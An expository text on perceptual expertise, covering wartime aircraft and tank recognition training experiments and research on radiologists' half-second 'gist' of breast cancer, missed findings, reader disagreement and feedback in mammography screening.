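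Flash training also aimed at the wrong skill. Planes usually appeared far away, and airmen needed to name them correctly before the planes came within range, but the training's designers had assumed that an airman would have only an instant between seeing a plane and firing at it. Gibson's unit tested recognition at simulated distances, using scale models against the sky. All 86 observers recognised a P-40 fighter from the side at half a mile. About half could still name it at two miles, and a tenth at four. From the front, only 27% of another group could name it at half a mile, because it looked so much like other fighters.

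Another experiment bears more directly on the dispute about stated cues. Six classes, about 185 cadets in all, learned the same planes from the same flashed slides and had the same amount of review. In three classes, the instructors taught only the "total form" and never mentioned a feature. In the other three, they pointed out a standard set of features for each plane. At the end, the total-form cadets named an average of 40.0 slides out of 45, and the others named 41.2.

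The training in the total-form classes was fairly close to that in the popular story, except that students saw each plane with its name before they had to guess. They reached 89% correct without being taught any features. The feature classes reached 92%, so naming the features added little, though scores this high left little room for improvement. Gibson calculated that chance would produce a gap this large once or twice in a hundred experiments, but he treated the cadets as independent even though they had learned in only six classes. The film test also favoured the feature classes, but not reliably. Some total-form students may have read about features in manuals outside class, which would have narrowed the gap.

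The total-form students kept asking how to tell closely similar planes apart, such as the C-46 and the C-47. Even when instructors showed both planes on the screen together, the students wanted the difference explained in words. Gibson concluded that teachers should concentrate on features that distinguish similar planes. Vicory later wrote that the experiment had shown such features to be particularly helpful, but the experiment had not compared them with any others.

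Guessing and then learning the answer made a much larger difference than naming features. In a further experiment, 280 trainees learned the names of 20 obscure foreign aircraft from one slide of each. About half saw every slide three times, for five seconds each time, and heard the aircraft's name. The rest began the same way, but on the second and third rounds they had to write down a name after two and a half seconds. They then saw the slide for another two and a half seconds, heard the answer and marked their own work. On a final test, the trainees who had only looked named about 10.4 planes and those who had guessed named about 14.6. The gap was nearly one standard deviation, compared with about a third of one for naming features.

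Forty guesses with answers, two for each plane, were therefore enough to produce a clear advantage. However, the test used the slides from the training, so a trainee might have recognised a picture without being able to recognise the plane from another angle. The test also came straight after the third round, and the trainees who had been guessing had already practised writing names at the speed it required. Even so, the result agrees with the later finding by Edmunds and colleagues that people learn simple visual categories better if they judge before seeing the label. Gibson thought that the flash system owed its success to the daily reviews and that its supporters had wrongly credited the flashes.

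He also had evidence that trained spotters could express some of what they knew. After the 30-hour course, 196 students drew eight planes from memory. Their teachers had described each plane with phrases such as "beer-bottle fuselage", and the researchers counted how many of these features appeared in the drawings. Students who drew more of them also had better grades in recognition (a correlation of .61), and controlling for drawing skill made almost no difference. In the averaged drawings, many features were exaggerated, as in a caricature. Every student had heard the descriptions, so the experiment cannot show whether the words caused the exaggeration.

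### Learning the plane or learning the picture

After the war, the American services combined the two methods, describing the parts first and then drilling with flashes. In Britain, Charles Sargeant, who edited a military journal on recognition, introduced another system in about 1956. A student worked alone with two books on a group of similar aircraft. The first had named photographs from several angles, and the second had 120 to 140 photographs without names. The student compared each unnamed photograph with the first book until every identification was correct. No instructor pointed out features, so students had to find the differences themselves to match the photographs. Vicory reports that this system worked better than WEFT in Allan's experiment.

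In the 1960s the Human Resources Research Office, which worked for the US Army, designed a course called STAR that used both feedback and stated cues. Judges sorted 16 aircraft into four sets by similarity. The instructor showed two planes from a set side by side and asked students to name them and describe the differences. The students then practised on one picture at a time, writing down a name before they saw the answer. The class moved on to a new set only when it averaged 80% correct, and it kept practising the earlier sets. By the sixteenth 50-minute session the class averaged 95%.

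The researchers then tested the students on smaller pictures that showed the same aircraft in new views. The STAR students averaged 61%, while students from the Army's combined WEFT and flash course averaged 20%. STAR had taken about 50 minutes per aircraft, compared with 22 for the combined course. Vicory, who worked for the office that designed STAR, doubted that the extra time explained the result, but he accepted that nobody had tested this. Some of the STAR students' fall from 95% to 61% presumably came from the smaller pictures, but it suggests that a score on familiar views can greatly overstate how well someone will do on new ones. Vicory listed retention among the questions that still needed study.

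Horsey writes that armies now teach soldiers to attend to specific, highly diagnostic cues. For aircraft, he refers readers to Allan and to two later works, Goettl's *The spacing effect in aircraft recognition* (1996) and Ashworth and Dror's *Object identification as a function of discriminability and learning presentations* (2000). He adds that people develop some ability to tell different tanks and aircraft apart just by seeing them, and that explicit training can significantly improve this ability.

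### One sentence about a turret

Biederman and Shiffrar, who taught novices in a minute to sex chicks from photographs, ended their paper with an even shorter lesson on telling NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks. They printed side views of four NATO tanks and three Warsaw Pact tanks, adapted from US Army training materials. Their rule was that a tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely curved, without notches. They write that anyone who has read this rule can sort all seven tanks perfectly.

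They chose this cue because an edge looks curved or straight from almost any angle, whereas its apparent length and degree of curvature depend on where the observer stands. People also distinguish curved edges from straight ones quickly, but they judge differences in length or degree of curvature slowly and inaccurately. The cue still has to be in view, and someone facing the front of a tank can't see the back of its turret.

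Biederman and Shiffrar point out that most people have seen tanks on television without working out the rule. This shows little about feedback, because viewers are not trying to sort the tanks and nobody corrects them. The researchers did not test the rule with participants or on tanks outside the figure.

Seven tanks is also a very small sample. Suppose each tank has a one in two chance of having some feature, such as a particular hatch, regardless of its alliance. The chance that this feature divides the seven exactly by alliance is 2 in 128, or 1 in 64. Someone who compared 44 unrelated features would have about an even chance of finding at least one that sorted all seven correctly by luck. The turret rule is probably not just luck, since designers in one country tend to reuse shapes. But its perfect score on the tanks that suggested it is weak evidence that it will classify other tanks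 correctly.

A new model may not follow the rule, and a soldier who knows only the rule will classify it as confidently as a familiar tank. The rule can also fail when a country changes alliances. Poland had Soviet-designed tanks when it joined NATO in 1999, so a soldier using the rule would have classified an ally's tanks as hostile. Gibson mentions a similar problem with aircraft, since an enemy could fly a captured plane.

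A scheme for aircraft from Gibson's unit had the same weakness. The researchers drew up a chart that sorted the 40 or so planes by engines, tails and noses until one or two features distinguished each plane from those it resembled. They used close to the minimum number of features so that students could spend their time on practice. But adding one plane could make a feature no longer unique, so every new aircraft could have meant revising part of the chart. The Army Air Forces changed the list often enough that training films went out of date. The problem grew after the war, when aircraft looked increasingly alike, according to *Aircraft Recognition*, a chapter in a British training manual.

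## What radiologists see in half a second

Samuel Renshaw flashed pictures of aircraft to train beginners, but radiology researchers use flashes to test how much experts take in before they have time to search an image. In *Interpreting chest radiographs without visual search* (1975), Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018), the radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy. That figure is given without a false alarm rate, so it can't be converted into a d′.

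Kundel and Nodine proposed that radiologists read an image in two stages. At first glance, an experienced reader compares the whole image with a mental template of normal anatomy. The reader then looks more closely at any part that differs from the template to decide whether it is disease. Later eye-tracking studies fit this account. Experts looked directly at 67% of breast cancers within a second of seeing the mammogram, and spent most of the remaining time checking for anything else.

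The template can guide the eyes only if the first impression includes a location. Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and their colleagues think radiologists can also get a first impression that something is wrong without knowing where. Researchers call both kinds of impression "gist". Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, compare the first kind to glancing at a kitchen and knowing roughly where to look for the toaster. They compare the second to glancing at a shelf of textbooks, which is enough to know that it probably holds no romance novels but doesn't help you find a particular book.

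People can judge the average size or tilt of many objects at a glance without recognising any one of them. Evans and Wolfe suggest that radiologists pick up the texture of breast tissue in the same way. In *The gist of the abnormal* (2013), their team found that radiologists had a d′ of about 0.7 after seeing mammograms for a quarter of a second, and about 1 after two seconds. People without medical training performed at chance. When the radiologists had to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breasts after a half-second view, they did no better than random clicking.

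### Four experiments on the half-second signal

In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to. They tested 49 breast specialists, who had read an average of more than 7,000 cases each in the previous year. The images came from 120 pairs of mammograms, half from women with cancer. The cancers were subtle masses or tissue distortions. The researchers left out calcifications because it would be no surprise if someone noticed a bright white spot.

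Each image appeared for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances. The radiologists then rated the likelihood of an abnormality from 0 to 100 and, except in the experiment with small patches, clicked on its most likely position. They received feedback only on a few practice images, so the experiments measured a skill they already had.

| What the radiologists saw | d′ against comparable normal images |
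|---|---|
| Both breasts of a woman with cancer in one | 1.14 |
| A breast with cancer beside a breast from a healthy woman | 0.66 |
| A breast with cancer beside the cancer-free breast of another patient | 0.40 |
| A single breast with cancer | 1.16 |
| A single cancer-free breast, from a woman with cancer in the other | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, unfiltered (third experiment) | 1.06 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
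| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 0.26 |
| A small patch of tissue without the cancer | 0.33–0.40 |

The first experiment tested whether radiologists rely on symmetry. A woman's breasts usually look alike, so a mismatch could indicate cancer. When each pair combined breasts from different women, every pair was mismatched, and the radiologists did worse but still beat chance. The second experiment showed one breast at a time, and d′ was as high as for natural pairs. Symmetry may help radiologists detect cancer, but they can also detect it without comparing the breasts.

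Most surprisingly, radiologists in the second experiment could tell the healthy breast of a woman with cancer from the breast of a woman without cancer, although the image contained nothing for them to find. The first experiment fits this result less well. If both breasts of a woman with cancer carry the signal, a cancerous breast should be easier to judge beside another cancer patient's healthy breast than beside a healthy woman's. Radiologists instead scored lower when the healthy breast came from another cancer patient (0.40 against 0.66), though the difference was not reliable with 14 radiologists and 20 images of each kind.

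In the third experiment, the researchers filtered the mammograms to leave either the fine detail or only the broad, blurry patches of light and dark. Radiologists did nearly as well with the fine detail as with the full image, but barely beat chance with the blurry version. The signal therefore probably lies in the fine texture of the tissue, whereas in ordinary scenes people tend to grasp the coarse layout first. Raat and Evans followed this up in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* by testing expert radiologists with several filters.

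The fourth experiment used square patches that each showed about an eighth of a breast. Radiologists did best when the patch contained the cancer. But they also beat chance on patches without it, and did about equally well whether those patches came from the breast with cancer or the other breast.

Evans and colleagues argue that these weak local signals could add up to the result for whole breasts. If eight patches provide independent evidence, a reader who combines them perfectly multiplies d′ by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, which gives roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Because the patches contained no cancer, the fairer comparison is with a whole cancer-free breast, which had a d′ of only 0.59, rather than with a single breast with cancer, which had 1.16. The shortfall probably means that patches of the same breast repeat much of the same information, or that radiologists can't combine it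 all in half a second.

### Whether the first impression includes a location

In all three experiments that asked for a location, the radiologists' clicks landed on the cancer no more often than chance would predict. With natural pairs of breasts, 21% of clicks were correct. Random clicking would have scored 18%, the average share of the breast that the target areas covered.

Carrigan and colleagues object that failing to find a difference is not evidence that none exists. A click just outside the edge of a mass counts as wrong, even though the radiologist had some idea where the mass was. Radiologists also sometimes say "abnormal" by luck and then click in the wrong place.

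Twelve readers, with an average of 22 years' experience, viewed 160 images of single breasts for either a quarter of a second or a full second. Half of the images contained one mass. Dense breasts, in which white glandular tissue can hide a mass, made up half of the set.

| Breast and viewing time | d′ | Clicks on the mass (chance: 4.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low density, 0.25 seconds | 2.39 | 35% |
| Low density, 1 second | 2.31 | 55% |
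| High density, 0.25 seconds | 0.44 | 11% |
| High density, 1 second | 0.82 | 24% |

Readers located the mass more often than chance in every condition. When the researchers also accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of a mass, the score for dense breasts at a quarter of a second rose to 20%, against a new chance level of 9%.

The researchers then calculated how often an imaginary reader, who detects a mass only by locating it and otherwise guesses, would correctly guess "mass" but click in the wrong place. In dense breasts, the real readers did this no more often than the imaginary one. In the easier breasts they may have done it slightly more often, but there were only about four such trials, too few for a statistical test.

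These results support Kundel and Nodine's account for cancers that form a distinct mass. They don't rule out a signal of abnormality that gives no location, because the two teams used different images. Carrigan and colleagues chose single masses averaging 27 millimetres, while Evans and colleagues' cancers averaged 18 millimetres and included distortions with no clear edge. Carrigan and colleagues also accept that their objection does not apply to the opposite breast, where there is no mass to locate. Radiologists probably use both kinds of gist, with a visible mass attracting their eyes and the surrounding tissue adding a weaker hint that something is wrong.

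*Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that measurements a computer takes across a whole mammogram can predict radiologists' first impressions of it. This offers some independent support for the weaker hint.

### Mammograms from years before the cancer

If the tissue itself looks different, it might do so before any cancer is visible. Brennan and colleagues tested this with 23 breast radiologists and physicians in Australia and New Zealand. They showed them 200 single mammograms in random order, for half a second each. The mammograms came from five groups of 40, one of them normal, and the researchers measured how well each reader could tell the other four groups from the normal one.

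| Mammogram | Median AUC | Roughly equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| Two years before diagnosis, with signs visible in hindsight | about 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Cancer-free breast, cancer in the other | about 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Two years before diagnosis, no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.2 |

For the early mammograms with no visible sign, the effect was small but consistent, with 20 of the 23 readers scoring above 0.5. The effect remained when the researchers removed the two images with the highest ratings.

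But all the readers judged the same 80 images. If the breasts in the normal set happened to look unusually clean, nearly everyone would have scored above chance. The statistical test is therefore better evidence of how other readers would do with these images than of how anyone would do with new ones.

A second study with different images makes this explanation less likely. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, tested 59 readers in four groups. The images came from an English hospital, and the "abnormal" ones were taken three years before a cancer became visible. American radiologists had a d′ of 0.21, British radiologists 0.22 and British radiographers 0.21, with AUCs of 0.53 or 0.54. The radiographers were not doctors, but they had trained to read mammograms and did so regularly. At a d′ of 0.21, an unbiased reader would classify about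 54% of images correctly if half the images were abnormal.

Those three groups saw only early mammograms and normal ones. The fourth group, 18 American radiologists, saw the early mammograms mixed with visible cancers, which is closer to clinical practice. They detected the visible cancers (d′ 0.88) but could not reliably tell the early mammograms from normal ones (d′ 0.13). The stronger signals from the visible cancers may have made the weaker signal in the early mammograms harder to detect.

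The researchers then looked separately at the six radiologists who read only breast images and saw 6,000 to 8,000 cases a year. These six had a d′ of 1.0 on the early mammograms, almost as high as their 1.14 on visible cancers. This result needs a good deal of caution, and Evans and colleagues call for repeating it with readers chosen in advance. If these six averaged 1.0 and all 18 averaged 0.13, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, which is worse than guessing. Inexperience could explain a score of zero, but not a negative one. It seems more likely that chance exaggerated the difference between the two subgroups.

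Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, compared radiologists' performance with half a second and unlimited viewing and found no consistent difference. The signal was weak in both conditions. On this evidence, a longer look neither strengthens nor destroys the impression.

### Whether the signal is breast density

Dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer, and density is visible at a glance, so the radiologists might simply have rated dense breasts as more suspicious.

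In the 2016 experiments, two other radiologists rated the density of every image. Someone who judged cancer from these ratings alone would have had a d′ of about 0.26 on the full set, well below the radiologists' score of more than 1. The density ratings also barely correlated with the suspicion ratings (0.02 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second). In the small patches, density carried no information about cancer, yet the radiologists still did better than chance.

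The evidence was weaker for the opposite breast and the mismatched pairs, where radiologists scored about as well as they could have from density alone. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that a larger experiment in which the same people rated both density and suspicion might find a connection.

In the 2019 study, the same people rated both density and suspiciousness. They rated dense breasts as slightly less suspicious, the opposite of what the density explanation predicts. When the researchers kept only images that a reader had placed in the second of four density categories, the American radiologists' d′ was 0.24, about the same as before. Brennan and colleagues also found no significant difference in density between their normal mammograms and any of the other groups. Density is therefore unlikely to be the signal, although it can hide the signal, since the American radiologists' d′ fell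 to −0.28 for breasts they put in the densest category.

### Adding the first impression to other evidence

A weak signal could still be useful if it caught cancers that careful reading missed. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, asked 19 radiologists to judge 60 difficult cases twice, without telling them that the cases were the same. The radiologists first saw each case for half a second and later examined it normally. The average AUC was 0.77 for the glimpse and 0.90 for the normal reading.

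A radiologist's first impression had almost no correlation with the same radiologist's later rating for the 19 cancers (0.01), and only a weak one for the normal cases (0.24). The first impression therefore did not seem to be just a poorer version of the careful reading. Multiplying the two ratings raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two readers.

Some of this gain may come from the rating scales. The careful readings used five grades, so many cases tied, while the glimpse ratings ran from 0 to 100. Multiplying the two ratings breaks the ties, which would help even if the glimpse ratings only reflected the same evidence on a finer scale.

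In a second experiment, the researchers combined radiologists' judgments from a glimpse with the score of a deep-learning system that scans a mammogram piece by piece for local signs of cancer. On 80 cases, the system alone had an AUC of 0.79, the averaged judgments of 53 radiologists had an AUC of 0.76, and the combination reached 0.88. This apparently large improvement is uncertain because there were only 20 cancers, and the confidence intervals for the system alone (0.63 to 0.89) and the combination (0.79 to 0.94) overlap considerably.

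No clinic could ask 53 radiologists to glance at every mammogram. Adding just one radiologist's glimpse improved the system's AUC for 34 of the 53, and the average gain was about 3%. The experiment did not compare the glimpse with an ordinary reading by the same radiologist. An ordinary reading might have helped the system as much or more, since combining two imperfect judgments often improves accuracy when their errors differ.

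Individual first impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the study's minimum standard of reliability (0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement), and none reached 0.75, the threshold for good reliability. Agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31. Averaging many readers' ratings cancels much of this noise, which helps explain why the average of 53 readers did so much better than a typical individual.

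### Cases read per year

Radiologists must learn to see this signal, since untrained people performed at chance in the early experiments. Among the 41 readers in the 2019 study who were shown only early and normal mammograms, the number of mammograms a reader had examined in the past year explained about 20% of the variation in d′. Years of experience and the share of working time spent on breast imaging explained practically none of it.

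Evans and colleagues conclude that the skill comes from seeing large numbers of images. The radiographers matched the radiologists without the same medical education, which supports this. Years in the job are a poor measure of exposure, since a radiologist can work for decades and read few mammograms. But if only the total number of images mattered, years should have made at least some difference. Recent practice may help maintain the skill, or people who are already good at it may end up reading more mammograms.

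The finding is uncertain, because Gandomkar and colleagues found that neither weekly caseload nor years of experience predicted their 19 radiologists' first impressions, although both were related to accuracy in normal reading. However, their study was less likely to detect an effect of caseload, since its sample was smaller and 13 of the 19 read more than 100 cases a week.

It is also unclear how much of the skill comes from feedback. Only about 0.3% of women screened have cancer, so 5,000 mammograms contain about 15 cancers. Radiologists with high caseloads therefore mostly learn what normal breasts look like, which is what Kundel and Nodine's template would require. A radiologist who passes a mammogram as normal will find out years later, if ever, that the woman developed cancer, so radiologists could hardly have learned to recognise these early mammograms from direct feedback. They may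 have learned the texture from visible cancers, for which they do get biopsy results, or noticed departures from the normal. Experiments that teach the skill to novices can separate these possibilities better than surveys of experts.

### Why a d′ of 1 cannot support a diagnosis

A d′ of 1 is less useful in screening than in a test where half the images show cancer, because very few screening images do. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 300 of them have cancer. The table shows what would happen at three cut-offs if radiologists flagged women based on a half-second glimpse with a d′ of 1.

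| Share of healthy women flagged | Cancers flagged, out of 300 | Healthy women flagged | Share of flagged women who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (unbiased reader) | 207 | about 30,800 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 117 | 9,970 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 28 | 997 | 2.7% |

With the middle cut-off, about one flagged woman in 86 has cancer, and the glimpse misses 183 of the 300 cancers. With a stricter cut-off, a flagged woman is more likely to have cancer, but the glimpse misses over 90% of the cancers. Ordinary screening in North America also recalls about 10% of women, but it finds 70% to 80% of cancers, according to figures that Evans and colleagues cite. That would be 210 to 240 of the 300, about twice as many as the glimpse finds, with a similar number of false alarms.

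Results in actual screening could be worse. Every experiment used an enriched set, in which cancer is more common than in screening, and readers become more reluctant to call an image abnormal when cancer is rare. When the 2019 paper appeared, nobody had studied how this affects gist judgments.

These researchers suggest treating the first impression as a risk factor, like breast density, that might lead a clinic to watch some women more closely, not as a way to diagnose cancer. Real screening provides some evidence for this. Brennan and colleagues cite studies of women whom radiologists recalled because something felt wrong, although they could not locate a cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large or aggressive cancers as women who were not recalled.

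For predicting future cancers, though, d′ is about 0.2. At that level, a radiologist who flagged 10% of the women who will stay healthy would flag only about 14% of those who will develop cancer.

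## Missed findings and disagreement among expert radiologists

Radiologists miss many findings even when they have all the time they want. American researchers discovered how many in the 1940s, while looking for the cheapest way to screen large numbers of people for tuberculosis. They X-rayed everyone at a Veterans' Administration institution with four kinds of film. Five experts met to agree on how to describe what they saw, then read all the films (Yerushalmy, 1947, *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*).

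On the large celluloid films, which were the usual standard, one expert found signs of tuberculosis in 50 of 1,256 people and another in 100. The experts reread these films two or three months later. One of them had initially missed 22% of the people he called positive on his second reading. He had missed 24% to 30% of his positive cases on the three cheaper kinds of film, so his own inconsistency explained most of what looked like a fault in the cheaper film.

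The study could not show which expert was right, because nobody had independently established who had signs of the disease. Yerushalmy instead counted a person as positive if at least three of the five experts did, which gave 61 cases. By that standard, each of the cheaper films missed 10% of these cases. Others suggested that two people should read every survey film independently, as many European breast screening programmes now require.

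L. Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist, made these findings widely known. In *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*, Garland (1949) wrote that each expert had been astonished to find that he disagreed even with himself. Ten years later he reported that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of chest films with signs of disease, flagged 2% of the clear ones, and contradicted themselves 20% of the time. A friend who was a professor of radiology hoped he would stop this research because it was "so morale-disturbing".

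Later studies of everyday practice found errors in only 3% to 4% of examinations. This is compatible with Garland's 30%, because that figure is a share of the films that showed disease and most examinations are normal.

### Ten radiologists, then 108

Unlike the tuberculosis researchers, Joann Elmore and colleagues (1994) could check radiologists' readings against the patients' actual diagnoses. Ten radiologists each read 150 mammograms. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 27 of the women, and three years of follow-up had found none in the other 123. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it. Any two radiologists typically agreed 78% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, this is a kappa score of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

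For a quarter of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up. Kopans (1994), in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, objected that the study's design amplified the disagreement. The rate of disagreement between pairs of radiologists supports his objection. Ten radiologists make 45 pairs for each woman, and only 3% of all pairs disagreed this much. That is about 200 pairs, or five or six for each woman affected, which suggests that usually only one or two radiologists differed from the rest.

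A larger American survey, published in 1996, sampled 50 accredited mammography centres at random. Their 108 radiologists read the same 79 mammograms. Their hit rates varied by at least 40 percentage points, and the share of healthy women they would have sent for a biopsy varied by at least 45. But their AUCs differed by at most 11 points, so much of the disagreement came from where they put the cut-off. The differences in ability were still important, because a small change near the top of the AUC scale reflects a large change in d′. For example, an increase in AUC from 0.85 to 0.96 corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 1.5 to 2.5.

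*Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, from AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the research, describes similar variation among 24 radiologists in 8,734 ordinary screening mammograms. The radiologists read these at work, where they might behave differently than in a test. More recently trained radiologists raised two to four times as many false alarms as older colleagues.

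### Accuracy and agreement today

Double reading still misses some cancers. In the control group of a Swedish trial, it found 73.8% of the cancers that came to light either at screening or before the next one was due, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Germany's programme, which also uses double reading, detected 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an early analysis of the Swedish trial in which the control group's recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) was 2.0%. The North American rate is about 10%.

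When two readers disagree, the case usually goes to other readers for a decision, called arbitration. In records of about 125,000 women screened by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), arbitration took 7,740 further readings, or about one for every 16 women, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, so the readers probably disagreed less often than this.

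Individual radiologists differ in both caution and ability. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader with the highest hit rate found 89.1% of the cancers and flagged 9.2% of the healthy women. The one with the lowest false-alarm rate found 81.5% and flagged 3.2%. Their d′ values were close, at about 2.6 and 2.7, so they differed mostly in caution. But the average first reader found 84.3% and flagged 15.5%, a d′ of only about 2.0, so readers also differed in ability.

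Radiologists disagree about CT scans as well as mammograms. In a 2010 study, three experienced radiologists re-read 90 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without knowing the earlier interpretations. They disagreed with their colleagues' readings 26% of the time and with their own earlier ones 32% of the time. With so few scans, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### How a radiologist misses something

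A radiologist may miss a tumour by never looking at it, by looking at it without recognising it, or by noticing it and deciding that it is harmless. Eye tracking helps to tell these apart. If the eyes never came near the tumour, the search failed. If they passed over it briefly, the radiologist probably did not recognise it, and if they stayed on it for a long time, the radiologist probably considered it and dismissed it. This is an inference, since a long look does not prove that the radiologist was considering a tumour. By one common estimate, 60% to 70% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice the abnormality, and the rest are misjudgements of something they noticed.

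Radiologists also sometimes stop too soon after finding one abnormality, a mistake known as "satisfaction of search". In one experiment, they reported 75% of the abnormalities in examinations that contained one or two, but only 41% in examinations that contained three or more.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

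The radiologists' failure to see the gorilla shows that directing someone's eyes to the right place does not always make them notice what is there. It does not mean that they would overlook a tumour of the same size, because the gorilla was not a sign of disease and nobody had asked them to look for it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology papers of this kind, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

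Training may make this kind of miss more likely. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. They think this is probably a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to ignore details that did not help them match prints. The same habit would be a disadvantage in a job where unexpected problems matter as much as familiar ones.

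### Missing what is rare

People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment from Wolfe's laboratory, they missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up searching sooner and become less willing to report a target in an unclear image. Another is that they get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they sometimes press it by mistake.

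Screening radiologists face an extreme version of this problem, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. To find out whether it affects them, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms into the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months, under invented names. Half of them showed a cancer, but they were added slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case during ordinary reading. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

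| | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged | d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| In the laboratory (50% cancers) | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Most of the cancers were therefore detectable, at least by someone who expected to find them.

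Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a shift in the cut-off. The last two columns, calculated from their error rates, show such a shift, but d′ also differs. Rarity may also make people search less thoroughly, which would lower their ability to tell the images apart. This is uncertain because the difference in false alarms was not statistically reliable, and Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on the AUC in an earlier laboratory study.

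Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the clinical readings were real work and the laboratory readings were a test, and each inserted case had only one reader in the clinic but six in the laboratory. The significance test appears to treat the six readings of each cancer as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the clinical readings by the six radiologists who did both parts. A cleaner experiment is probably impossible, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

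A trainee's score on a test set enriched with rare cases is a poor guide to how many such cases they will miss at work. People searching images in laboratory experiments miss fewer rare targets if they first see a short burst of images in which targets are common. Evans and colleagues suggested looking for similar changes that would be practical in clinics.

### What screening teaches the reader

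Screening readers see few cancers to learn from. Britain's screening programme expects its readers to read at least 5,000 cases a year. In the NHS records, double reading found about 8.7 cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader at the minimum would see about 44 detected cancers a year. A professional chick sexer handles 44 male chicks in less than six minutes. American rules require only 960 mammograms every two years. At three or four cancers per 1,000, a radiologist who reads only the minimum would see fewer than two cancers a year.

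The reader also learns the correct answer in only a small share of cases. The next table applies the rates from the Swedish trial's control group to 5,000 women. Sweden's detection rate is lower than Britain's, partly because many of the women screened there are younger.

| Decision and outcome | Women | When the reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, has cancer | 25 | Usually within weeks |
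| Recalled, has no cancer | 75 | Usually within weeks |
| Cleared, cancer diagnosed before the next screening | 9 | Up to about two years later |
| Cleared, no cancer diagnosed before the next screening | 4,891 | At the next screening, or never |

Feedback is therefore prompt for the 100 women recalled and slow or absent for the other 4,900. A negative biopsy or clear scan reveals a false alarm, but a miss at first looks like a correct decision. A missed cancer goes undetected while it grows, until the woman notices a lump or returns for screening. By then she may have moved or changed hospitals, and even if she hasn't, someone must find the old mammogram and show it to the person who read it. Some slow-growing cancers never cause symptoms, so a reader who misses one may never find out. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, readers get good feedback on the cases they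 flag but poor feedback on those they pass.

Double reading helps to some extent because a second reader can reveal a miss almost immediately. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, which covers the same NHS records, puts the first reader's detection rate at 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate for double reading is 8.7, which implies that the second reader and arbitration add about six cancers for every 5,000 women. First readers can learn from these misses if someone tells them about them.

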